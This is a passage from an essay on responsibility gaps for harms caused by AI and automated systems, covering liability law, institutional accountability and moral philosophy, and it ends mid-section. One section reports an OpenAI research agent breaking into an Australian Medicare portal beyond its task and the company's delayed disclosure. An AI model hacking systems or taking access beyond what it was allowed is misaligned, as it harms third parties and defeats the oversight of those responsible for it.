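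- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it, often in terms of service that customers must accept.

When many people are involved, it can be hard to work out who did what, but the other three barriers are largely excuses that customers, courts and lawmakers could stop accepting.

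Some people blame the computer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving AI systems. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, 39.6% of responses assigned some fault to the AI system itself, as did 37.1% in a scenario about lost data. The company that deployed the system had contributed to the harm in both. In two scenarios where the company hadn't, the figures were 15.6% and 9.5%. Some jurors wrote that the AI had failed to take reasonable care. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) explains that dogs can injure people but can't be held liable, and the law treats AI systems in much the same way. No one will pay for the machine's share of the fault unless a court transfers it to somebody else.

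A person in charge can also encourage this confusion. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and autonomy*, use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's own responsibility behind a technology or process so that others don't demand an account of the results. Suppose a minister wants to spend less on aid and orders software that refuses every doubtful case. When applicants complain, she tells them that an objective algorithm made the decision. Whether or not the policy is defensible, it was hers, and she wrongs the applicants by concealing that. This can work even when the software is accurate and easy to understand.

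Companies may also try to shift responsibility to their customers. Tech Policy Press's *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that talk of irresponsible users distracts from more concrete failings, such as the lack of effective age checks on Replika, a companion chatbot.

Most people who avoid responsibility are probably less calculating. Buddeberg recalls the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of how people excuse their part in exploitative industries. They say they didn't know, they were working for someone else, or competition left them no choice. Everyone involved in the aid office could make at least one of these excuses, sometimes truthfully. Young therefore wanted to supplement blame with a responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust process or benefits from it.

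### The operator in the Uber crash

Sometimes a person is blamed, but mainly the one who happened to be closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this, and Yeung applied it to people who supervise automated systems. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

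On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone and gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

The investigators also found a good deal wrong with Uber's system. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. They criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to supervise its operators or keep them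 from becoming complacent.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor concluded there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person the tedious task of watching a machine that rarely needed her, and could have foreseen that her attention would wander. Tracing responsibility back from her lapse leads to the people who designed that job and removed the other safeguards. None of them faced criminal charges, but they could still be to blame, because criminal law requires proof that a particular defendant committed a particular offence.

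Ordinary judgement may also favour blaming the operator. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews research showing that people generally see later events in a chain as more responsible for the outcome than earlier ones. One study found that this tendency almost disappears if the earlier person broke a rule and the later one didn't. Vasquez had broken a rule, which made her easy to blame.

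### Whether the victim can find the person

The Safety Board could reconstruct the crash because it had the car's data and the power to investigate, but an ordinary victim has neither. Lauwaert and Oimann compare this problem to stepping in chewing gum. Somebody dropped the gum and deserves a reprimand, but the person who stepped in it will never find out who it was.

Lauwaert and Oimann interpret the 1987 ferry disaster in a similar way. A crew member was asleep and left the doors open, someone else failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Pettit used the disaster to show that individual blame can fall short of the harm. Lauwaert and Oimann think that several people were responsible, and that the difficulty is knowing how much each was responsible for. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) allows for this distinction. It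 proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and the other about control.

A victim may find it hard to tell whether no one is responsible or whether the responsible party can't be identified. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) considers AI agents assembled from parts that different companies supply. The parts may interact in a way that causes harm even if none of them is defective. The paper concludes that no company is then culpable enough to blame, and that victims have nobody to hold accountable. Someone who thinks responsibility can always be traced would reply that whoever allowed untested combinations to run took a foreseeable risk. But the victim can't make that case without evidence of what each part contributed, so the paper argues that companies should have to produce such evidence before they can enter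 the market.

The refused applicant is in the same position. If the ministry kept no record of who set the income rule, tested the software and approved it, someone is responsible, but she can't find out who. Better records would solve that problem. They wouldn't help if they showed that everyone had taken proper care. She would then need someone with a duty to deal with her complaint whether or not they had done anything wrong.

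## Accountability without a blameworthy person

On the institutional view, law and organisation can give the refused applicant most of what they would have wanted from a blameworthy person, even if everyone in the aid office took proper care.

If a lazy official had refused her, his fault would have given her a claim to compensation and his superiors a reason to make sure he didn't do it again. He would also have owed her an explanation, and she would have had someone to blame or forgive. One person often fills all these roles, but the roles can be separated.

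### Liability without fault

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to show that the defendant was careless, but not under strict liability. For example, a manufacturer must pay for the damage its defective product causes, however careful it was. One reason for this rule is that the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers by charging slightly more, while the victim would have to bear her loss alone.

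Having to compensate victims can also prevent mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €2,000 in debts and late fees. A second check of everyone's income would prevent 50 wrongful refusals a year and cost €60,000. A ministry that had to compensate every victim would spend the €60,000 to save €100,000, and nobody would need to prove that omitting the check was careless. But if only a quarter of the victims discovered the mistake and claimed compensation, the check would save the ministry just €25,000, and it would be cheaper to leave it out.

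The most important new law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

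Several provisions deal with problems that learning systems and many hands create for blame:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's engineers could not avoid paying by showing that the system had learned its mistake after they released it.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.
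- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also help a claimant who faces excessive technical difficulties in proving her case, provided she shows that a defect is likely.
- If the victim can't identify a liable company within the EU, she can ask the distributor. A distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable itself.
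- Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability to the victim.

Liability without fault still doesn't cover every harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so a good diagnostic system might misdiagnose a patient without being defective. The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

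The refused applicant faces a more basic obstacle because she has lost only money. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so she would have to rely on some other law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government expected to meet the deadline. Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) says the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in the second half of 2025. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*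 (2026) reports that in Britain the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

A victim who relies on strict liability still has to find a defendant and prove a defect. New Zealand dropped both requirements for personal injuries in 1974. Anyone injured in an accident there, even a tourist, can claim from the Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body that pays for treatment and rehabilitation and usually replaces 80% of lost earnings. The money comes from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners, and from general taxation. In exchange, injured people gave up the right to sue for compensation, although they can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Since 2005, patients injured by medical treatment have not had to show that anyone made a mistake.

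This handles the financial side of responsibility gaps very well, because payment doesn't depend on whether anyone was at fault. Danaher's proposed social insurance fund for victims of machines would work similarly.

The scheme is less good at preventing accidents. A reckless driver pays much the same levy as a careful one, so New Zealand has to rely on the police, safety inspectors and professional bodies to discourage carelessness. Patients can also receive a payment without learning what went wrong. To find out, they can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, a separate office that can investigate and publish a finding against a hospital or doctor.

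A similar fund for wrongful refusals would be harder to run. A doctor can confirm a broken arm without asking how it happened, but the fund could not pay a refused applicant until somebody had reopened her file and established that she qualified, which is most of the work of an appeal.

### The company as the responsible party

Pettit thinks an organisation can not only pay but also deserve blame as a single body. On his account, others may fairly hold an agent responsible for a choice if the choice is morally significant, the agent can judge the options on the evidence, and it has enough control to act on its judgement. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its procedures. The committee that cut pay against the wishes of all three members could have decided differently, so an employee who finds no member to blame can still blame the committee.

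Pettit compares holding an organisation responsible to how parents treat a child as a little more responsible than she is, in the hope that she will grow into it. An organisation that faces blame has a reason to set up the checks it lacked. Holding it responsible also stops people from escaping blame by forming a company to do wrong for them.

This conflicts with Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, in which companies and ministries can act but cannot bear responsibility. If he is right, an organisation can create a gap but can't fill it. Either way, punishing an organisation is imperfect, because shareholders pay a company's fine and taxpayers, who may include the applicant, pay a ministry's.

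Christian List extended the comparison to software in a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. Checking for a liability arrangement is much easier than checking whether a system functions as a moral agent.

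Courts and tribunals hold companies responsible without settling whether a company is really an agent. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, but the airline refused the reduction because another page on its website ruled out claims after travel.

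In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarized this argument as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", the idea for which the case became famous. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

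Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He found the airline negligent, rather than strictly liable, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He attributed the negligence to the company, so he never had to ask which employee had written, tested or approved the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt got the money about 15 months after buying the tickets, assuming the airline paid on time, and learned little about the cause of the mistake. An employee had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. At the tribunal, the airline did not say what kind of chatbot it was.

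### Responsibility accepted in advance

People who are angry at a company may still want a human being to face them. In a 2015 paper on automated warfare, Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The agreement could be that person's only causal connection to a particular killing. Champagne and Tonkens see this responsibility as something the person accepts in exchange for the prestige of high office. They were replying to Sparrow, who had not considered that someone might volunteer to take responsibility.

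Under their arrangement, a general has to answer for every weapon, whereas in Tempe most of the blame fell on the person nearest the machine. This gives the general a strong reason to ask how well the weapons work before signing. If no general will sign, that is useful evidence about how reliable the weapons are.

But people probably can't become blameworthy by agreement. If a man offers to take the blame for his brother's burglary, the police may be able to punish him, but he still didn't commit it. Kiener makes a related distinction in his 2022 paper on whether people can bridge the responsibility gap at will. He rejects the idea that a commander can take on liability to blame and punishment in this way, but argues that people can make themselves answerable just by declaring it, even after the harm has happened, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it.

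Kiener's version seems right about what a volunteer can honestly offer. But a minister who volunteers can give the applicant more than sympathy only if they can see the records and change the decision. Organisations that name an owner for each automated system face the same difficulty.

An individual also could not compensate 3,000 families for their lost benefits, so the volunteer would need the ministry or an insurer to pay.

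### Legal personhood for AI systems

All of these arrangements need a person or organisation to pay or answer for harm, and none may exist. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They suggest that the law could treat the agent itself as a person for some purposes.

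Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities assign because it is useful, and they think lawmakers can assign some parts without the others. For instance, an AI agent could be subject to penalties and able to make contracts without having a vote. They do not claim that the agent is conscious or rational. New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017, in recognition of its place in the life of the local Māori people, without declaring that the river had a mind. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had earlier argued that software can be a moral agent without being responsible, but Leibo and colleagues' argument doesn't require software to be a moral agent.

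Their closest precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. The authorities arrest it in port, and if the owner doesn't come forward to defend it and settle the claim, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues think a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need an address, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identity, so that people can find it and enforce a judgment against it.

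The comparison between ships and software agents is weakest on how much seizure helps the claimant. A shipowner usually comes forward because the ship is expensive and there is only one of it. Software is easy to copy, so an owner who loses one copy can run another. And if an agent with €10,000 in its account causes €1 million of damage, seizing everything it has pays only 1% of the claim. Lawmakers could require each agent to carry insurance, but then the insurer would pay most of the compensation, and lawmakers could require a company to insure the agent without making the agent a legal person.

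Giving the aid office's software legal personhood would be harmful, because the software has an obvious owner. The ministry could then tell an applicant to sue the software rather than the ministry, which is the same kind of protection Rivers thought Air Canada was asking for. Leibo and colleagues think the case for personhood is strongest when a system has no owner or its owner can't be identified.

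The table compares the five arrangements on the four things a blameworthy official would have provided.

| Arrangement | Compensation | Preventing repetition | Explanation | Someone to blame or forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Good for the kinds of loss the law covers | Good if most victims claim | Only what a court makes the defendant disclose | No, since paying implies no fault |
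| No-fault scheme | Very good | Weak without separate regulators | Needs a separate investigator | No |
| Company as group agent | Good if it is solvent | Good, since it can change its own procedures | Possible, but the company may say little | Yes, if Pettit is right |
| Person who accepts responsibility | Poor without an employer or insurer | Depends on her authority | Good if she has the records | Someone to question, though perhaps not to blame |
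| Legal personhood for AI | Limited to the agent's funds or insurance | Weak if the software has copies | Poor | No |

A government could make the ministry strictly liable for wrongful refusals and also have the minister answer for the software in parliament. For Tasioulas, something would still be missing. Neither the ministry's compensation nor the minister's statement comes from someone who considered the applicant's case and stood by the ruling, and the institutional view has no substitute for that.

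### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, raising many of the questions about who should answer for an AI system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

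The news took three months to reach anyone who could act on it:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
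| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company says its models "took actions we did not intend" and attributes the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". The government set up a taskforce to investigate, review other cyber incidents involving AI, and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three more government bodies whose systems may have been affected.

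Australia got an answer from the head of the company largely because it is a government. An ordinary person whose website the agent had entered could hardly expect a conversation with Altman. The public learned most of the timeline only in late November, when the minister for government services released the documents at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. In Bovens's terms, parliament was the forum, and the Australian government was the actor that had to account to it. OpenAI had no similar duty.

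Criminal law may not reach the person who gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, though someone who thinks responsibility can always be traced would ask who that was. Micallef Grimaud, writing about Malta, points out that the need to prove criminal intent is an obstacle when an AI system carries out the act, and OpenAI says nobody intended this one. The EU's directive would not have helped a government in Australia's position either, because it lets only individuals claim compensation for their injuries or losses.

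A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, fits the case better. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three members of the House of Representatives, only one of them a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

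Other American proposals set different limits on liability. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems on several grounds, including strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The bill would exempt organisations that only use the models and cancel any contract that would make them cover the developer's costs.

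Australian ministers were angriest that OpenAI had waited a month after finding the breach and then written to a public inbox. Even the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would have done little about this failure to explain. There was not much to compensate, because no one has found that the breach caused patients any loss. The Australian government may introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

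## Whether a process can be good when no agent behind it

A minister could compensate every applicant her software wrongly refused, and critics could still say that her automated aid office is not a good way to treat people. Whether she should agree depends partly on what "good" applies to. Both sides could be right, because she may mean that the office leaves fewer people without the money the state owes them, while her critics may mean that nobody in the office cares whether an applicant gets what the law promises.

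### What people call good

Rain that ends a drought is good even though nobody sent it. "Good" here describes a situation, and people can think one situation better than another without knowing who caused either. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who objected to much of what people say about justice, accepted in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that a situation nobody can change may be good or bad.

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that nothing is simply good. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car by pooling information in this way, because nobody can tell that it is good without knowing what it is. "Good" is like "big" in this respect, since a big flea is not a big animal. To say whether a hygrometer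 is good, a person has to know what hygrometers are for.

Geach thought that some nouns, including "event", are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. He considered it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. The murder was bad for Caesar as a living creature, but it suited his wish to be worshipped as a god, and it can also count as good or bad conduct by his killers. "Process" seems almost as empty as "event", so Geach would probably have asked what the process was supposed to do. An automated aid office can be good as an aid office if it does what aid offices are for.

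Calling a process good of its kind isn't yet moral praise. Geach's examples include a good burglar, and he points out that a good chess move need not be a good human act. Software could likewise be very good at deciding claims under a cruel law.

Geach's stronger thesis, that nothing is good or bad except as a thing of some kind, is harder to accept. Someone can think it bad that a nerve gas exists without thinking it a poor nerve gas. Geach could answer as he did about Caesar, by saying that the gas is a bad thing to happen to the people who breathe it. But then people who judge by results can still say most of what they want to say, because each wrongful refusal is a bad thing to happen to an applicant.

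Some philosophers reserve moral goodness for people's motives. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), held that only a good will is good without qualification. He allowed in the First Section that intelligence, courage, wealth and health are good in many respects, but thought they can turn bad in someone whose will is not good. He also thought that a morally good act must be done for the sake of the moral law, not merely conform to it. Suppose two officials each approve an applicant who qualifies, one because the law entitles her to the money and the other because his supervisor is watching. She gets the same sum either way, but only the first official has shown a good will.

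Software has neither motive. Later in the book, which other translators call *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws but only rational beings act according to their conception of laws. By this standard, a program that applies an income limit is closer to a falling stone than to an official who understands the limit and decides to apply it. The minister who bought the program may still have a good will, if she bought it to give people what the state owes them.

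People also call distributions just. John Stuart Mill, whom Hayek quotes, held that society should treat equally well everyone who has deserved equally well of it. If two nurses do the same work with the same skill, but one earns half as much because she lives in a poorer region, the difference is unjust by Mill's standard whether or not anyone chose it.

### Hayek on results that nobody intended

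Hayek thought it was confused to condemn the nurses' pay in this way. In *Mirage of Social Justice*, Lister counts him among the inspirations for what people sometimes call neoliberalism. The "mirage" in the title is Hayek's own word for social justice.

Hayek argues that only human conduct can be just or unjust, and that a situation can be unjust only if someone is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it. Calling a disease unjust, for instance, makes no sense unless one means to blame a creator. Market wages depend on the choices of millions of people, none of whom intended or foresaw what a particular nurse would earn, so Hayek concludes that her pay is neither just nor unjust. He compares the market to a game of skill and chance, in which players may insist that nobody cheats but can't sensibly demand that the result be just. He thought speaking of social injustice was as nonsensical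 as speaking of "a moral stone".

Friedrich Hayek conceded that many market outcomes would be very unjust if somebody had deliberately handed them out. He still praised the market, arguing that it uses information no single person could collect and has greatly improved everyone's chances of getting what they want. In his view, wages matter chiefly because they show people which work others need, so they often fail to reward merit. The market, in his terms, is good without being just. But if good results can make the market good, critics can also call it bad for its bad results, even if they can't call it unjust.

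Applied to automated decisions, this argument rules out one kind of moral criticism and the matching kind of praise. If a refusal by software can't be unjust because nobody intended it, an approval can't be just either, and the ministry shouldn't advertise its system as fair. Kant's view has a similar consequence, since a program has neither good will nor ill will towards applicants.

One reply to Hayek starts from his own words about allowing a situation to come about. Legislators can't foresee that a particular nurse will be badly paid, but they can know that nurses in her region usually are, and they can change taxes or benefits. Similarly, a ministry can know its error rate without knowing whom it will wrongly refuse. Hayek anticipated something like this reply, saying that such complaints implicitly blame people only for tolerating a system in which everyone may choose an occupation,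 and that a government able to correct the results would have to direct people's lives. That may be a good reason to put up with the nurse's low pay, but the complaint still makes sense. If a government could help her while barely restricting anyone's freedom, its decision not to would be conduct, which Hayek agrees can be unjust.

The essay *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* disputes another common criticism, that Hayek's view requires blind submission to whatever an unplanned process produces.

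Hayek distinguished society, which nobody directs, from government, which is an organisation and "ought to be just in all it does". A ministry hands out aid money under a law and for a purpose, so by his own account its refusal of a qualified applicant can be unjust even if no employee deserves blame. His argument that an outcome nobody chose is neither just nor unjust fits private credit better. Suppose ten lenders each use their own scoring software and all turn down the same borrower. Although each lender chose its own rule, none decided that she should be unable to get credit anywhere.

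### Doing evil without being responsible

Hayek would not call a result unjust unless someone was responsible for it. By contrast, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a program can be a moral agent, and a source of good or evil, without free will, mental states or responsibility.

They give three guidelines for deciding whether something is an agent. It must be interactive, meaning its state changes in response to what happens to it; autonomous, meaning its state can also change without outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer takes into account. An applicant who saw only the ministry's letters might conclude that the software was changing its own criteria, while an engineer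 who could inspect the learning procedure might see a fixed program doing what its designers set it up to do.

Morality then works as a threshold on the features the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. The verdict on the aid office therefore depends on the threshold. Suppose 8,000 applicants qualify and the software wrongly refuses 200 of them, or 2.5%. If the threshold requires paying every qualified applicant, the software is evil, and so is an office of officials with the same record. If the threshold is a maximum annual error rate of 3%, both are good. The definition doesn't settle which threshold to use, and the people who choose one can be asked to defend their choice.

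Floridi and Sanders accept that counting software as a moral agent is a drawback of their approach. They would also count animals and organisations. The standard notion of a moral agent, as Brey (2014) describes it, is narrower and covers beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to follow moral standards, and that are responsible for what they do. Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms aren't moral agents because they aren't sentient and therefore lack the moral understanding that a moral agent needs.

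Véliz seems right about what it takes to be answerable, but Floridi and Sanders don't claim that software is answerable. Their definition lets an investigator conclude that a system is doing evil, and switch it off, before anyone has worked out who is responsible. Calling software evil doesn't have to excuse the people around it, but the danger is that people will stop there and never work out who was responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi later addressed how to allocate responsibility when networks of people and programs act together.

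### Foot and the benevolent person

Philippa Foot, the philosopher who introduced the trolley problem, distrusted talk of good and bad states of affairs. In *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), an interview with Voorhoeve, she said she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with an idea like the best state of affairs, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. She tried to return the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, where it describes the kind of thing a benevolent person should want.

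This view ties goodness to virtue, but it doesn't require that a virtuous agent produce the good thing. A benevolent person should want rain in a drought. She should also want more people to receive the money they are owed, and she has no reason to want this less because software would bring it about.

Benevolence isn't the only virtue, however, and Foot thought that justice limits what a benevolent person may do. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), she objected to utilitarianism, arguing that people may sometimes do less than the best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes one of her examples, in which someone drives along a shore to rescue people from the tide. The driver may leave one person to drown to save five others, but may not run over and kill someone to reach them.

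Replacing officials with more accurate software looks more like the permissible rescue. Whether the ministry uses officials or software, it will fail to pay some people what it owes them, and those people will have the same kind of claim in either case. Foot's concern for justice would count against the software only if applicants also have a right to an answer from a person.

Foot differs more sharply from Floridi and Sanders about software itself. In her late book *Natural Goodness* she argued that moral judgement belongs to a form of evaluation that applies only to living things. A peacock without colour in its tail is defective, for example, because it needs the colour to find a mate. On that account a program can't be morally good or evil, though a benevolent person may be glad it exists.

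### Whether the dispute is only about a word

A simple way to test whether people disagree only about the word "good" is to forbid it and see what they still disagree about. Supporters of the automated office could say that it leaves fewer qualified people without money, decides claims correctly, and usually treats people with equal claims equally. A follower of Kant could say that nothing in it acts out of respect for the moral law. All of these statements could be true together, so some of the argument is about what "good" means.

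On Geach's approach, two people can agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether it is a good aid office, because they differ about what an aid office is for. The software may be an excellent aid office if the job is only to pay the right people, but if the job includes giving reasons to the people it refuses, an office that gives none is a poor one, however accurate it is.

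Someone who judges by results might try to accommodate the critic by counting an answered applicant as a better result than an unanswered one. But suppose a minister learns that if she stops her officials from answering 2,000 refused applicants, a neighbouring country will answer 4,000 of its own. She should stop them if answers matter only as good results, but not if her officials owe an answer to each person they refuse, much as someone should not break a promise to get two strangers to keep theirs. People who agree on what all the words mean could still disagree about what she should do.

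The table gives the verdict on the automated aid office for each reading of "good".

| What "good" applies to | Can the automated office be good? | If both offices make equal errors | If the software makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state of affairs | Yes | Neither is better, unless answers count as results | The software is better, unless lost answers outweigh the gain |
| A thing of its kind | Yes, if it does an aid office's job | Depends on whether the job includes giving reasons | Better at deciding claims, perhaps worse at explaining them |
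| A will | No, though the people who chose it may have a good will | Only the officials can show a good will | No change |
| A distribution | Yes, it can be just in Mill's sense | Neither is better if the errors fall on similar people | The software is better if it spreads its errors fairly |
| What a virtuous person should want | Yes | Depends on whether justice requires an answer | Benevolence favours the software, but justice may set limits |

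### How many wrongful refusals an answer is worth

When errors and costs are equal, any remaining reason to prefer the officials must come from process value. Tasioulas offers one such reason, that a judge can answer for the decision. But process value can also favour the software. Sparks and Jayaram, for example, think applicants are freer when no official's will decides their case. Even a small difference in process value, in either direction, is then enough to decide between the officials and the software.

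Now let the software make fewer mistakes, and set aside the argument about freedom. The officials wrongly refuse 200 people and correctly refuse another 1,900, and they answer to all of them. The software correctly refuses the same number and answers to nobody. If a wrongful refusal does €2,000 of harm, the officials are worth keeping only if

(people refused without an answer) × (value of an answer) > (wrongful refusals avoided) × €2,000.

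The left-hand side counts the people who deserve an answer, which may be everyone who is refused or only those who are wrongly refused. The result depends on which group is counted. The table shows how much each answer would have to be worth.

| Wrongful refusals by the software | If everyone refused deserves an answer | If only the wrongly refused do |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | about €5 | about €51 |
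| 150 | about €49 | about €667 |
| 100 | €100 | €2,000 |
| 20 | about €188 | €18,000 |

Five euros seems a modest price for a reply from the person who made the decision, so a ministry could reasonably keep its officials if the software avoided only five wrongful refusals. If it avoided 20, a reply would have to be worth nine times as much as avoiding the wrongful refusal itself, which is hard to believe. The officials' defenders would then have to rely on the interests of the 1,900 people correctly refused, who don't qualify for the money but may still want someone to tell them why.

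Applicants probably would not value an answer at €188. Many people hope that talking to the official will change the decision, but the error figures should already account for any mistakes that such conversations correct. That leaves only the value of an answer that does not change the decision. Some applicants would care about that, but many people poor enough to apply for aid would probably rather have the €188. Experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia support this view, since accuracy seemed to matter more to people than having a voice.

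The calculation also favours the staffed office by assuming that officials answer everyone they refuse. If they answered only half, 1,050 people would go without an answer in the staffed office, compared with 1,920 in the automated one. Each answer would then have to be worth about €414 to justify the staffed office's 180 extra wrongful refusals.

The ministry owes qualified applicants their money, and it will fail some of them under either arrangement. A critic may object to weighing those failures against missing answers, because if the ministry also owes applicants an answer, benefits elsewhere don't release it from that duty. Treating both claims as rights does mean that meeting one can't make up for failing the other, but the ministry still has to decide which failure is more serious. The missing payments seem more serious than the missing answers when people need the money to live on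 and the software avoids 180 of 200 wrongful refusals.

The balance might shift when decisions can change the course of a life, as Susienka would expect, but higher stakes don't guarantee it. A defendant facing a life sentence may care far more about having a judge who answers for the decision than an aid applicant does, but a wrongful conviction is also far worse than a wrongful refusal. With the same numbers of people, having someone who answers for the decision would still have to be worth more than about 9% of the harm of a mistake, however large that harm is.

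## What formal models show about procedures with no responsible person

The staffed aid office has an advantage in having officials answer for refusals only if some official is responsible for each refusal. When several officials decide together, it may be that no one is responsible, even if all of them were careless. Philosophers and computer scientists have used mathematical models to study whether any procedure can always leave someone responsible for a bad outcome.

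Many of these models start from the principle that people are morally responsible for their actions only if they had an alternative. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and criticised this principle in 1969. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call someone counterfactually responsible for an outcome if he had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This definition changes the principle's "only if" to "if", so the power to prevent an outcome is enough to make someone responsible for it.

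### Three reviewers and two flags

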